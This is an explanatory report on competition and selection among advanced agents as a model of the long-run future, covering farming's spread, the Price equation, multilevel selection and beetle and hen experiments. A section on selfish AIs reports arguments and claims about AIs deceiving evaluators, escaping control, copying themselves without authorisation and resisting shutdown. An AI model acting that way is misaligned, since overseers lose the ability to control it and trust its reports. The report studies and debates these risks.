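# Competition Among Advanced Agents at Several Levels as a Model of the Long-Run Future

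## What does it mean for advanced agents to compete at several levels?

Some views of the far future hold that competition, more than anyone's deliberate choice, will determine what the world contains. On these views, minds, groups of minds, states and whole civilisations keep competing for resources even after technology has stopped advancing, and whatever survives and spreads best ends up with most of the resources. Peace within a group does not end the competition, because the group still competes with other groups. The subject belongs to macrostrategy, the study of the large-scale forces and decisions that shape civilisation's long-term prospects, and draws much of its reasoning from economics and evolutionary biology.

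### The spread of farming

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* illustrates the idea with the prehistoric spread of farming. Farming yields more food per area of land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies supported larger populations. As these societies grew and fought foragers over land, the farmers tended to win. Foragers had to move away, take up farming or die, and after some thousands of years nearly everyone lived by farming.

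Early farmers won out over foragers even though they were hungrier and sicker. Allan Dafoe, the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, told 80,000 Hours that the health and welfare of the median human probably fell and stayed low until the Industrial Revolution. The popular historian Jared Diamond has called farming humanity's worst mistake, but Assadi rejects the word "mistake" because nobody made the choice. Stone Age people could not coordinate across a continent, and a band that refused to farm could not stop its neighbours from farming.

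Assadi offers this only as a plausible reading of the archaeological and genetic evidence. Some exceptions fit the explanation. Foragers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life while farmers had no ships that could reach them.

People made decisions at every step, and a band that took up planting had its reasons. Sociologists and historians of the "social constructivist" school use this point to dispute the idea that technology drives history. They argue that a close look at any episode shows only people with ideas and interests. Dafoe, who wrote his doctoral thesis on the dispute, replied in the 80,000 Hours interview that the close view cannot explain the large pattern. He said that a new technology only makes a change possible, and that military and economic competition pushes people to make it. Once one group gains an advantage by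 adopting the technology, the others must adopt it too or lose their resources to that group. On this account, each decision can be free and sensible even though nobody chose the overall direction.

### Selection, fitness and the evolutionary future

Biologists would call what happened to the foragers selection. Selection pressure is the tendency of variants that survive and spread better to become a larger share of a population, whether or not anyone intends it. Fitness is the rate at which a type of agent, practice or institution leaves successors in a given environment. Farming had high fitness on the arable land of the major continents, even though it made individual farmers worse off.

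Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) counts the copying of software minds and the spread of forms of organisation as "reproductive success", so fitness need not involve bodies or genes. A type's fitness also depends partly on laws, institutions and other people's attitudes, so a society can change which types are fit by changing its rules. In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubted that there is a single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Greater fitness also doesn't make a type better. Bostrom points out that if a plague killed every mammal, the pathogen would have proved fitter, but nobody would call the result good.

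Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean a future in which competition pushes the world "in a direction that almost no one would have chosen". His test compares the actual world with how it would have developed if the actors who were dominant before the competition began had been able to choose the world's course. If the two differ persistently and by a wide margin, the future is evolutionary.

The definition excludes three things. The first is a compromise between rival visions that the dominant actors could have agreed to at the outset, even if it satisfies nobody completely. The second is competition that people set up on purpose, as when firms compete for customers and politicians for votes inside a future that people chose. The third is human extinction. Failures of cooperation contribute to the danger of nuclear war and pandemics, but Assadi's term covers only the case in which civilisation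 survives and competition continues.

An evolutionary future, as defined here, might turn out well, and a chosen future might be bad if a tyrant chose it. The baseline is what the dominant actors wanted, which may be far from what most people wanted. Choosing well would also require knowing a great deal about distant consequences, and Assadi leaves open whether anyone could know enough.

Carlsmith declines to define "competition" but lists some features of central cases such as war, evolution and rivalry between firms. In these cases, something searches through possible strategies, either by planning or by variation and selection, and something is scarce. Both sides are agents of some sort, since two rocks that collide are not competing, and the outcome depends on more than luck. He is most interested in contests where the winner enters the next round with more power. This feature matters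 most over long periods, because it lets a small advantage grow into a large one.

### Levels of agency

A level of agency is a scale at which something acts as one agent. The agent may be a module of a mind, a whole mind, a group of copies, a power such as a state, or a civilisation.

Many of these levels nest, as they already do in today's living world. The economist Robin Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, notes that genes can coordinate within a body and creatures within a tribe, while at larger scales genes, creatures and tribes compete with little coordination. His blog post *Will Design Escape Selection?* adds cultures, empires, towns, firms and political factions to the list, and says that our best explanations of history's overall trends rely on competition and selection. Brian Tomasik's essay *The Future of Darwinism* compares a nation state's relation to its people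 with a person's relation to their cells. As Tomasik says, the comparison is loose, because citizens still compete with one another in markets, elections and the pursuit of status.

Because the levels are nested, ending competition at one level can leave it unchanged at the level above. Suppose a state taxes ceaseless work and subsidises people who keep time for art and friendship. That way of life may thrive within its borders, but the policy reduces output, and a neighbouring state that puts everything into growth will slowly overtake it. Bostrom concludes that in such a case selection "would simply reemerge at a higher level", and that the first state would end up marginal, extinct or forced to drop its policy. The same problem could return on a larger scale, and Assadi credits the researcher Lukas Finnveden with observing that it arises again whenever civilisations from different planets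 meet.

It is uncertain how strong the pressure would be at that highest level. A contribution to *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009) argues that competition-driven selection will end once a global society forms, because such a society has no direct or immediate rivals. It allows for some selection between planetary societies in the much longer term, if only because those that stay at home will have little influence on the rest of the universe. *Intelligence or Evolution*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, raises a more basic doubt. It argues that cells joined into bodies, and people into tribes, firms and civilisations, so anyone who expects many comparable agents with different goals to persist has to explain why this trend towards cooperation would stop before it included all of them.

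Levels can also succeed one another in time, as more capable agents follow less capable ones. The usual candidates to follow biological humans are artificial intelligences and emulations. Emulations, also called uploads, are hypothetical software copies of human brains that would think as the originals did and could themselves be copied. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes a population of AIs that copy themselves until they reach the limit of the energy available on Earth, in the solar system or in the galaxy, and then undergo strong selection. It traces this picture to Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, where the inhabitants are emulations. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that selection could favour selfishness in such agents even if nobody designed them to be selfish.

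However, being replaced as a worker is different from losing all influence. Carlsmith thinks it almost certain that biological humans will become uncompetitive at almost all forms of labour. He compares this to parents who hire a security guard because they care about their children. The guard does the work, but the parents' values direct it. Humans might likewise stop doing the world's work while their values continued to direct it. Whether those values could compete with other values is a separate question, which Carlsmith considers harder.

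The nested and successive relations can hold at the same time. For example, a firm staffed by emulations might drive out a firm staffed by humans, and competition between firms would then replace human workers with emulations.

### What might bring the contest to rest

Much of the argument concerns technological maturity, the state in which nearly all physically possible useful technology has been developed. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998), a paper on interstellar settlement, assumes unchanging technology and defends the assumption as plausible once physical laws are well known and inventors have explored a very wide space of designs. At maturity, agents would no longer compete to invent, but they could still compete for land, energy or matter. Some futurists expect a mature civilisation to be able to shape the world however it likes, though Carlsmith questions this.

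If selection moves up a level whenever a group makes peace internally, one way to stop it is to form a group that has no rivals. Bostrom calls this a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent threats to itself. It could be a democracy, a dictatorship, a dominant AI or a set of global norms with effective enforcement, so it need not be a world government.

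Lock-in means fixing values or institutions so firmly that they last for an extremely long time. It often appears alongside the singleton in this literature, but either could exist without the other. A singleton could keep revising its aims, and several secure powers could each lock in their own.

### Two ways of being outcompeted

Bostrom worries mainly about the fate of what he calls eudaemonic agents, which keep consciousness and activities valued for their own sake, such as humour, love, art and play, even when this makes them somewhat less efficient. Their rivals have given up whatever does not help them compete. Bostrom distinguishes two possible outcomes for eudaemonic agents in this competition.

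Agents that lose the competition could die out as their rivals gradually acquire their resources and leave them nothing to live on, which is the usual result when one organism outcompetes another. Or they could survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while making up an ever smaller fraction of the population and controlling an ever smaller fraction of its wealth. Some Andamanese, for example, still live by foraging in a world that belongs almost entirely to the descendants of farmers.

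Bostrom counts it as a disaster if eudaemonic agents survive but their share of resources shrinks, because of the lost opportunity. Suppose they hold one star system and their rivals another, and the rivals then settle a thousand more. The eudaemonic agents keep their system, but their share drops from a half to about a thousandth. The rivals have consumed space, sunlight and matter that would otherwise have served more meaningful purposes, and Bostrom likens them to a fire. He also doubts that the eudaemonic agents would be safe. Strict property rights might protect what they already own, and they might claim some new territory, but more efficient rivals would eventually get everywhere else first.

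The argument depends on what would otherwise have happened to those resources. If the eudaemonic agents would never have reached the thousand star systems, they lose little when someone else takes those systems. Bostrom accepts a version of this point, allowing that agents without eudaemonic qualities could be beneficial on balance, even while reducing the eudaemonic share, if they increase total resources enough. He aims to maximise the resources that eudaemonic agents hold, or at least to keep them from falling to zero. A falling share is therefore bad in his view only when it reflects resources that could have been put to better use.

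### Where the idea comes from

In 1998, Hanson published an early formal model of the idea, in which selection eventually determines how settlers behave at the frontier of space. In a 2004 paper on minds and societies, Bostrom argued that evolution could keep producing complex, intelligent organisation while eliminating everything people care about.

Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) popularised the theme under the name "multipolar traps". In such a trap, competitors can gain an edge by sacrificing some other value. *Rat King 1518*, a later essay on Alexander's, quotes the principle that those who make the sacrifice prosper and those who refuse die out, until everyone's relative position is about the same as before but all are worse off in absolute terms. Alexander considered authoritarian rule as an escape, but concluded that a society under it would probably lose to unconstrained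 foreign civilisations. Competition would therefore continue between societies even if a ruler suppressed it within one.

Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, introduced the term "value erosion" for the permanent loss of much of the future's value through competitive pressure. He generalised from safety. Developers in a race have reason to cut corners on safety, and decision-makers likewise have reason to sacrifice any value that trades off against competitive performance. His present-day examples are privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly. Assadi then separated the descriptive question of whether humanity will choose its future from the question of how good an unchosen future would be.

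In the 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?", Carlsmith revisits this line of thought and says he thinks Alexander's essay does not adequately separate two kinds of contest that call for different remedies. In the first, every participant ends up worse off than under an available alternative, so all of them have reason to end the contest. In the second, one side's values are themselves a handicap, and the side that benefits has no reason to stop.

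This report assembles the model from these authors' works. None of them sets it out in full or calls the whole model "existential competition." The phrase is a good name for one part of the model, competition in which the loser ceases to exist or permanently loses its influence over the future.

Assadi identifies three conditions that could each, in principle, prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that bring military or economic advantage but lead to outcomes almost nobody wants. Strong multilateral coordination could let separate powers refrain from such practices together, without a central government. A strong defensive advantage could let each community ignore its competitors, as the most isolated islanders once could.

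## Why might selection continue after technology has matured?

Farming spread because it fed more people than foraging did. Competition of this kind could continue even after nobody can invent anything better, because selection requires only a population whose members differ, pass on their differences and spread at different rates. A technologically mature civilisation could still contain such a population.

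### What selection requires

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave the usual statement of the conditions for selection in *The Units of Selection* (1970), which reduced Darwin's theory to three principles. Individuals vary in form, physiology and behaviour. The variants survive and reproduce at different rates. Fitness is heritable, meaning that parents who contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring who do so too. None of the principles refers to genes, and Lewontin thought they could predict change at every level of biological organisation.

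The chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes Lewontin's 1985 version, in which he required heritable traits instead of heritable fitness and called the three conditions "necessary as well as sufficient". The newer wording covers more cases because, as the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith observed, a trait can evolve even where fitness is not heritable. His *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) also proposes two formulations of his own.

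A mature civilisation would probably have much variation. Hanson expects that distant descendants who are free to redesign their minds and bodies will do so in many different ways. In the *Introduction* to his book *The Age of Em*, he adds that vast distances would limit travel and communication, dividing the universe into many local cultures.

Inheritance would be stronger than it is today, because a copied program resembles its parent far more closely than a child resembles its parents. Practices and institutions can also spread by imitation. Even agents that live forever and never copy themselves may still be subject to selection. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (2026) reports simulations in which selection changes the make-up of a population whose members never reproduce, only because some last longer in their environment than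 others.

Of the conditions for selection, differential spread is the most likely to fail. A civilisation might fix each agent's share of resources or limit how many copies anyone may make, so that its members could differ without any type gaining on the others. But someone would have to enforce such a rule for as long as the civilisation lasted.

### Time for an advantage to spread

Even a very small reproductive advantage can make a rare type dominant if the advantage lasts. Suppose that one agent in a billion belongs to a type that leaves 1% more successors per generation than the rest. The ratio of this type to the rest grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation, so the type makes up half the population when 1.01ⁿ = 10⁹, or after about 2,080 generations. After 1,000 generations it is still only about one agent in 48,000, but after 2,500 it is more than 98% of the population. Reaching half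 takes about 52,000 years with human generations of 25 years, but less than six years with software that copies itself once a day.

The calculation assumes that the advantage lasts throughout. Assadi argues that this assumption has failed in recent history because technology has changed too quickly. He cites the old complaint that generals always fight the last war, which makes sense only if the next war will be different. A practice that suits one level of technology doesn't have time to displace its rivals before the next level changes what works. Biologists call such a complete displacement a selective sweep. If technical change slows or stops, sweeps become possible again.

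This explains why many practices that look uncompetitive are common today. Assadi's example is that many countries restrict civilian nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and a looser policy would probably make those countries more competitive. Constitutions and the doctrines of world religions have also lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. Assadi accepts that deliberate choice and imitation explain more of the modern world than selection does, but he denies that we can infer much from this about a future in which technology stands still.

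Hanson similarly argues in *Long Views Are Competitive* that competition matters more over longer time horizons. A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will almost certainly survive the next year, but it is unlikely to stay profitable for decades. A person can ignore work and food if they care only about the next 24 hours, but not if they are planning for ten years. Hanson concludes that people who care about the far future should think more about competition than others do, and complains that most of them think about it less.

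The argument from stagnation is incomplete, because technology is only one part of the environment. Laws, alliances and the strategies of neighbours also determine which types are fit, and these could keep changing after technology has matured. If they changed quickly enough, they might prevent sweeps, as new technology does now.

On the other hand, selection might not require technological stagnation. It depends on how fast a type spreads compared with how fast its environment changes, and software can spread very fast. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that natural selection and the spread of culture are slow enough to limit how quickly living things adapt. Artificial agents do not have these limits, because their parameters and code can be changed directly and they can exchange vast amounts of information.

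### Population and output

A second argument is that selection will return as people become poorer. People today can keep habits that do nothing for their survival because they live far above subsistence, but Hanson's 2009 essay *This is the Dream Time* argues that this wealth is temporary. Income per head has risen only because total income has grown faster than population. If income merely doubled every century, it would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, and our galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms to produce it with. Growth in output must therefore slow, but population growth may not. Birth rates have fallen in rich countries, but groups such as the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect, grow much faster than the people around them. Unless strong central controls prevent it, Hanson expects such groups eventually to outgrow the economy and bring income per head down to near subsistence.

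He calls our era a "dreamtime", after the Aboriginal Australian term, because wealth protects people from the consequences of false beliefs and of values that do not help them survive. He expects long ages of slow growth and well-adapted behaviour to follow. He also thinks our descendants will be basically happy, so he does not see this future as tragic.

Bostrom reaches much the same conclusion from human psychology. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and hardly anyone does. People want sex and want to raise children, and these desires served reproduction well in the environment where they evolved. Bostrom calls their mismatch with the present environment an "evolutionary disequilibrium". If technology and society stayed as they are now, he would expect people to evolve either a direct desire for offspring or a strong dislike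 of birth control. Cultural change might raise fertility sooner than genetic change, and he notes that Hutterite women, whose religion treats high fertility as a blessing, have nine children on average.

For biological humans this would take a long time, since a couple can have only about one child a year and the child takes about fifteen years to mature. Copyable minds would not have this delay, because a copied emulation is already an adult with all the skills of the original. Bostrom thinks a population of emulations could double in days or less. Even if only a few wanted to copy themselves, they and their copies would soon outnumber everyone else. If a government guaranteed every emulation a minimum income and let them all copy freely, it would quickly go bankrupt, however well its economy did.

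Settling space would not prevent scarcity, because a population can grow faster than the region it settles. A population that doubles every year grows about 10³⁰-fold in a century. If it expands in all directions at the speed of light, the physical limit, the radius of the settled region grows a hundredfold between year 1 and year 100, and its volume grows a million-fold. Resources per head therefore fall by a factor of about 10²⁴. Slower reproduction only postpones this. If the population doubles once a century, the figures are almost the same between year 100 and year 10,000.

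Thomas Malthus made the original argument of this kind about food and population, but his predictions failed over the next two centuries. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) grants that his conclusion follows if population grows exponentially, resources grow only linearly and enough time passes, but objects to assuming those premises. The premise about resources looks much safer for the far future than it did for nineteenth-century farming, because it rests on the speed of light rather than a guess about crop yields. The premise about population is doubtful. Hanson and Bostrom both make it conditional on there being no limits to reproduction, and a reader who commented on Hanson's essay thought that societies would impose limits wherever reproduction caused trouble. But such limits would have to apply almost everywhere, because population would keep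 growing in any place without them.

Another reply to Hanson, published by Econlib (2009), is that people who have few children would lose only their share of the population, since their number need not fall if each family replaces itself. A comment on *Long Views Are Competitive* argues that states that restrain their populations should defeat states that do not, because a state whose people live at subsistence has no surplus to spend on war or investment. The commenter exempted futures dominated by AIs or emulations, where a larger population might itself be the surplus.

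Hanson has since revised his account. In *Dreamtime Drift* (2024), he says he had noticed the recent fall in cultural variety and selection pressure but had thought too little about how its effects might change within the present era. He says he had also not considered how hard and painful it might be to raise selection pressure again.

### Could perfect copying stop selection?

Living things keep producing new variants partly because they copy their genes imperfectly. Bostrom expects advanced civilisations to make copying errors in software negligible by using error-correcting codes, and to check that each copied mind is identical to the original before running it. They might also encrypt the instructions of self-replicating machines so that any random change would almost certainly destroy the machine instead of producing a new variant.

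Bostrom doubts that preventing copying errors would prevent new variants, because minds also change as they learn and grow. They may add abilities whose side effects nobody can fully predict, or pick up ideas that alter what they want. Emulations that bought and combined mental modules from one another might behave in ways that no single module would suggest. As a partial remedy, Bostrom suggests that an agent could let trusted friends, or an earlier copy of itself, reverse any change that the agent would not have approved of beforehand. He thinks a society might have to forbid experiment, enhancement and social reorganisation to rule out new variants entirely, and he regards such a "fossilized" world as undesirable in itself.

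Accurate copying also does nothing about the variants that already exist. The Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change, shows why. It divides the change in a population's average for any trait into two parts:

change in the average = covariance of the trait with relative fitness + average change from parent to offspring

The covariance term measures the extent to which fitter individuals have more of the trait, and the other term covers mutation and anything else that makes offspring differ from their parents. Perfect copying makes this second term zero but doesn't change the covariance. If the trait is fitness itself, the equation then reduces to a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, in which mean fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. For example, if half a population leaves one successor each and half leaves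 three, mean fitness is 2 and the variance is 1, so the next generation's mean is 2.5. The mean keeps rising until only the fitter type is left.

Error correction can make selection more effective. When mutation is frequent, a very fit type may lose to a less fit one, because most of the fitter type's offspring mutate into something worse, while the other type's mutants still do fairly well. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, describes this effect, called "survival of the flattest", in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) and notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed it. Perfect copying would remove that protection for less fit types. Bostrom observed that some people alive today would make many copies of themselves if they could, and that if they became emulations, faithful copying would preserve the disposition that let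 them spread.

Selection eventually runs out of variance to act on, and change stops, if one type fills the whole population and no new types arise. Assadi treats this as one of the two main ways an evolutionary future could come about. The industrial revolution overturned the farming societies that had displaced foragers, but no further revolution would follow technological maturity. The winning practices could then last indefinitely, even though almost nobody had chosen them. The long-run future would contain very little competition, but past competition would still have shaped it.

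### Design instead of selection

Many people expect conscious planning to replace selection. In *Will Design Escape Selection?*, Hanson observes that H. G. Wells relied on selection for the dystopia of *The Time Machine* and on planning for the utopia of *Things to Come*, and he thinks writers who are hopeful about the future still follow this pattern. He objects that the complex structures people build to restrain competition "rot" over time. He is generalising from human organisations, whose members die and disagree with their predecessors. Assadi suggests AI systems that do not age or forget might preserve a society's values much better.

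Intelligent agents might design the variants, as engineers design aircraft, or decide which variants spread, as dog breeders do. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, think that control over what spreads matters more. Lewontin's conditions do not specify where variation comes from. If rival firms or powers each carefully design their own successors, some designs will still spread faster than others, and selection among them will continue and may well speed up. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, points out that AI systems could inherit traits that their predecessors acquired, and could improve by design instead of waiting for a useful mutation.

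Yet design also removes a reason to expect fitness to rise. Harris models AI evolution as movement through an infinite tree of possible programs. Each program designs its successors, and humans decide how much computing power its descendants receive, which sets its fitness. Lineages never return to an earlier program. In this model fitness can fall forever, most simply when there is a single line of programs and each designs a slightly worse successor. Whether a program's descendants take over depends on the long-run growth rate of all its descendants, which Harris calls its lineage exponent, rather than on its own fitness.

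Harris also assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, one that starts a line of descendants just like itself. With these assumptions, the population's fitness converges on the highest value that any reachable program has. A civilisation with perfect error correction could presumably make locked copies whenever it liked, so the second assumption fits technological maturity better than the present. The model leaves out a good deal, including communication between AIs and any ability to adapt their designs to what others do.

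Boudry and Friederich argue more broadly that selection will matter less as intelligence increases. Humans have already brought their livestock and crops under deliberate control, and they now codify and revise legal systems and languages that once simply evolved. In rich countries, birth and death rates have fallen so far that selection on humans has weakened. They ask why AIs far more intelligent than humans would submit to a "bumbling process of blind and unguided evolution" when they could design their own successors.

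Their question is a strong one for a single agent or a group that can act together, but it has less force for several rivals, because each may control its own successors completely while none controls which rival grows fastest. The evidence from birth rates is also open to dispute, and a few centuries of data cannot resolve it. Boudry and Friederich read the fall in fertility as a step in a long retreat of natural selection, while Hanson and Bostrom read it as a temporary state that the faster-growing groups will end.

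### Would selection favour selfish AIs?

The best-known application of Lewontin's conditions to AI is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a 2023 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks argued that AI systems would meet all the conditions because there would be many different AIs, developers would base new ones on old ones, and customers would adopt some more widely than others. Millions or billions of AI generations might pass within one human lifetime. He expected selection to favour "selfish" behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. His main example compares an AI told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second has more options, so it will tend to outperform the first, and firms under competitive pressure will tend to adopt it.

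Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions cover the breeding of dogs as well as the evolution of wolves, but only blind selection, with no breeder in charge, reliably produces selfish animals. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. AI systems are domesticated in the same way, because people decide which ones to develop and release. Competition between firms does not change this if customers and regulators reward safety. Flying, for example, has become much safer even though airlines compete fiercely.

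The two philosophers accept that domesticated AI could be dangerous, since an army could breed AIs to kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that if AIs escaped human control, copied themselves and competed for resources over many generations, selection would probably produce agents that seek dominance and resist being switched off.

Biologists took up the argument in 2026. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguished "breeder" scenarios, where humans control reproduction and set the criteria, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. Boudry answered that they had exaggerated how close the dangerous kind was. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argued that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders of very complex systems can judge them only by outward behaviour, and testing behaviour may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They added that AI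 systems had already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and had done so without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responded that breeders selected animals by outward traits for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He also rejected the claim that AIs already deceive people for their own ends. A moth's false markings serve its genes, which spread when the deception works, but in his view a deployed language model's future spread does not depend on whether it fools anyone. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides disagree mainly about how near the danger is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, asked for measurable criteria that regulators could use to determine when a system had become capable of evolving.

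Judging by Harris's model, Boudry's point about deception depends on how people choose among AIs. If an AI gains computing power both by being useful and by deceiving the humans who evaluate it, and the two gains add together, selection increases both usefulness and deception. A breeder can therefore produce deceptive AIs without wanting them, even though nothing in the process is blind in Boudry and Friederich's sense. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on objective tasks instead of by human judgment.

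*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (November 2026) presents a more hopeful model of when selection would favour AIs whose behaviour benefits humans, without assuming that any AI cares about human welfare. Such behaviour can spread if humans restore helpful AI lineages that have suffered losses, because benefiting humans then protects a lineage against risk. For this to work, humans must direct their help accurately enough to the AIs that benefit them, and those AIs must continue to need it. That need would be hard to sustain at technological maturity, when AIs could presumably build and repair their own hardware.

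## How do parts and wholes come into conflict?

A trait that helps an agent beat the other members of its group can weaken the group against rival groups. A soldier who hides during a battle is more likely to survive than one who fights, but an army in which most soldiers hide will lose. Selection can therefore push in opposite directions at two levels of agency, and the result depends on which push is stronger. Biologists call this multilevel selection and have studied it mainly through altruism, behaviour that lowers the actor's own fitness and raises someone else's.

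### Selection between groups and within them

The Price equation can separate the two levels. *The Price Equation Program* gives a simple version for a population divided into groups that contain two types of individual, here cooperators and non-cooperators:

Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(w Δp)

Here p is the share of cooperators in a group, and Δp is the change in that share over one generation. A group's fitness, w, is its growth relative to the average for all groups. The covariance is positive when groups with more cooperators grow faster. The last term averages the changes inside the groups, giving more weight to groups that grow more. The change in the overall share of cooperators therefore equals selection between groups plus selection within them.

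Suppose there are two groups of ten. Group A has eight cooperators and group B has two. Each member leaves 1 + 2 × (its group's share of cooperators) offspring, minus 0.2 if it cooperates. Everyone therefore gains from living among cooperators, but cooperators leave fewer offspring than the other members of their group. Offspring have the same type as their parents.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
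|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.16 |
| Offspring per non-cooperator | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.64 |
| Cooperators in the next generation | 19.2 of 24.4 (78.7%) | 2.4 of 13.6 (17.6%) | 21.6 of 38 (56.8%) |

The cooperators' share falls within both groups but rises overall, because group A grows much faster than group B. Selection between the groups adds 8.5 percentage points to their share and selection within the groups subtracts 1.7, for a net rise of 6.8.

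Kin selection theory gives the same answer without comparing groups. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner 2020) derives the theory's central result, Hamilton's rule, from the Price equation. Under this rule, a costly trait spreads if −c + br > 0, where c is the cost to an individual with the trait, b is the benefit of having partners with it, and r is how much more likely individuals with the trait are to have such partners. In the example, c is 0.2 and b is 2. The average cooperator lives in a group that is 68% cooperators, counting itself, and the average non-cooperator lives in one that is 32% cooperators, so r is 0.36. The benefit is then 2 × 0.36 = 0.72, well above the cost, and cooperation would spread at any r above 0.1.

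The value of r depends on whether partners share the trait itself. Biologists call it "relatedness" because kinship is the usual reason that individuals with the same trait interact. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* points out that altruists lose out if they help individuals who resemble them in every other respect but are not altruists.

### What reverses the result

Small changes to the example make cooperators lose. If migration between the groups had left them with six and four cooperators instead of eight and two, r would be only 0.04, and the overall share of cooperators would fall from 50% to 48.4%. Their share also falls if the groups do not compete. Suppose each group's land can feed only ten members, and the surplus offspring die at random. Group A then gains nothing from its faster growth, and the cooperators' overall share drops to 48.2%.

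The reversal is slower if the descendants of A and B never mix and keep growing by the same rule. The overall share of cooperators then rises for five generations, to about 70%. By that point 96% of the population belongs to group A, so selection between groups has almost no further effect, while cooperators keep losing ground within A. Their share of the population falls below half in the sixteenth generation, and they eventually disappear. Cooperation lasts only if new groups keep forming in a way that brings cooperators together again, for example when a few relatives leave to found a colony.

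These requirements made many biologists doubt that selection between groups matters much. In the first half of the twentieth century, biologists often explained behaviour as good for the species. George Williams and John Maynard Smith attacked such explanations in the 1960s. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) recounts that this critique implied group selection needs restrictive conditions, such as small groups, little migration and the frequent extinction of whole groups. Lecture notes from the University of Utah add that selection among groups has fewer chances to act, because individuals are replaced every generation while a group may last for many.

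Gardner thinks the long dispute between supporters of kin selection and group selection had little substance, since both theories divide up the same covariance between trait and fitness. Most biologists accept that the two are mathematically equivalent. Martins and Nomura, who reviewed 94 studies, reply that the mathematics does not identify causes. If a group grew quickly only because its members would do well anywhere, the mathematics would still show selection between groups, even though belonging to the group made no difference to anyone. Similarly, a state or firm that outgrows its rivals may be better organised or may only have more productive members.

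### Experiments with beetles and hens

Experimenters can impose selection on groups. Wade (1976), in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, kept flour beetles in many separate populations and started a new round every 37 days. In one treatment the populations with the most adults founded the next round, and in another those with the fewest did. The treatments diverged within three or four rounds and at times differed from the control populations by more than 200%. In the controls, where selection acted only among individual beetles, the average population fell from over 200 adults to about 50 in nine rounds. Flour beetles eat one another's eggs and young, and changes in the rate of cannibalism contributed to the differences.

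Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, applied group selection to egg production. Hens crowded into cages peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers often trim their beaks to limit the damage. A breeder who picks the best layer in each cage may be picking the bird that did the most harm to the others. Muir instead housed each family of hens together and kept or rejected the whole family based on its performance. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, and eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation.

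By the sixth generation, the selected hens died at about the same rate as unselected hens caged alone (9.1%), which suggests that they had almost stopped killing one another. Because the groups were families, the result is as much a success for kin selection as for group selection. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* reports that in thale cress, a small plant, selecting whole groups changed leaf area but selecting individual plants did not.

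In all these experiments, a person made groups compete and chose which ones would reproduce. The experiments show how strongly a population can respond to group selection, but not how often group selection occurs in nature. In *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*, Marín, Clark and colleagues found 280 studies that they count as support for multilevel selection, 100 of them in the field. They included any study that measured selection at more than one level, even if selection among individuals was stronger. In the 25 studies that allowed a direct comparison, selection was about equally strong at both levels, though the review notes that journals tend to publish positive results.

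### How rivals become parts of one agent

Sometimes a group of competitors becomes an individual itself. Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called such events major transitions in evolution. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* lists the eight they proposed in 1995. In three of these, separate genes joined into chromosomes, single cells into animals and plants, and solitary insects into colonies. In a typical transition, things that could once reproduce alone come to reproduce only as part of a larger whole. They divide the work, and new ways of storing and passing on information appear. Those that did not join often survive. Bacteria and solitary insects, for instance, are still common.

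The Antikythera chapter argues that farming, cities, industry and now AI are further transitions. It compares city dwellers, who could not survive alone, to the cells of a body. The comparison is weaker for reproduction, since people can still have children without a city or an AI system.

A transition requires a mechanism that keeps the parts from competing, and biologists know of several. One is that many animals grow from a single cell, the fertilised egg. Every cell in the body then carries the same genes, apart from new mutations, so there is little genetic variation for selection among the cells to act on. A mutation that reaches an egg or sperm will be in every cell of the resulting offspring, where it helps or harms the whole body. This bottleneck reduces variation within bodies and increases it between them, which makes the within-group term of the Price equation close to zero.

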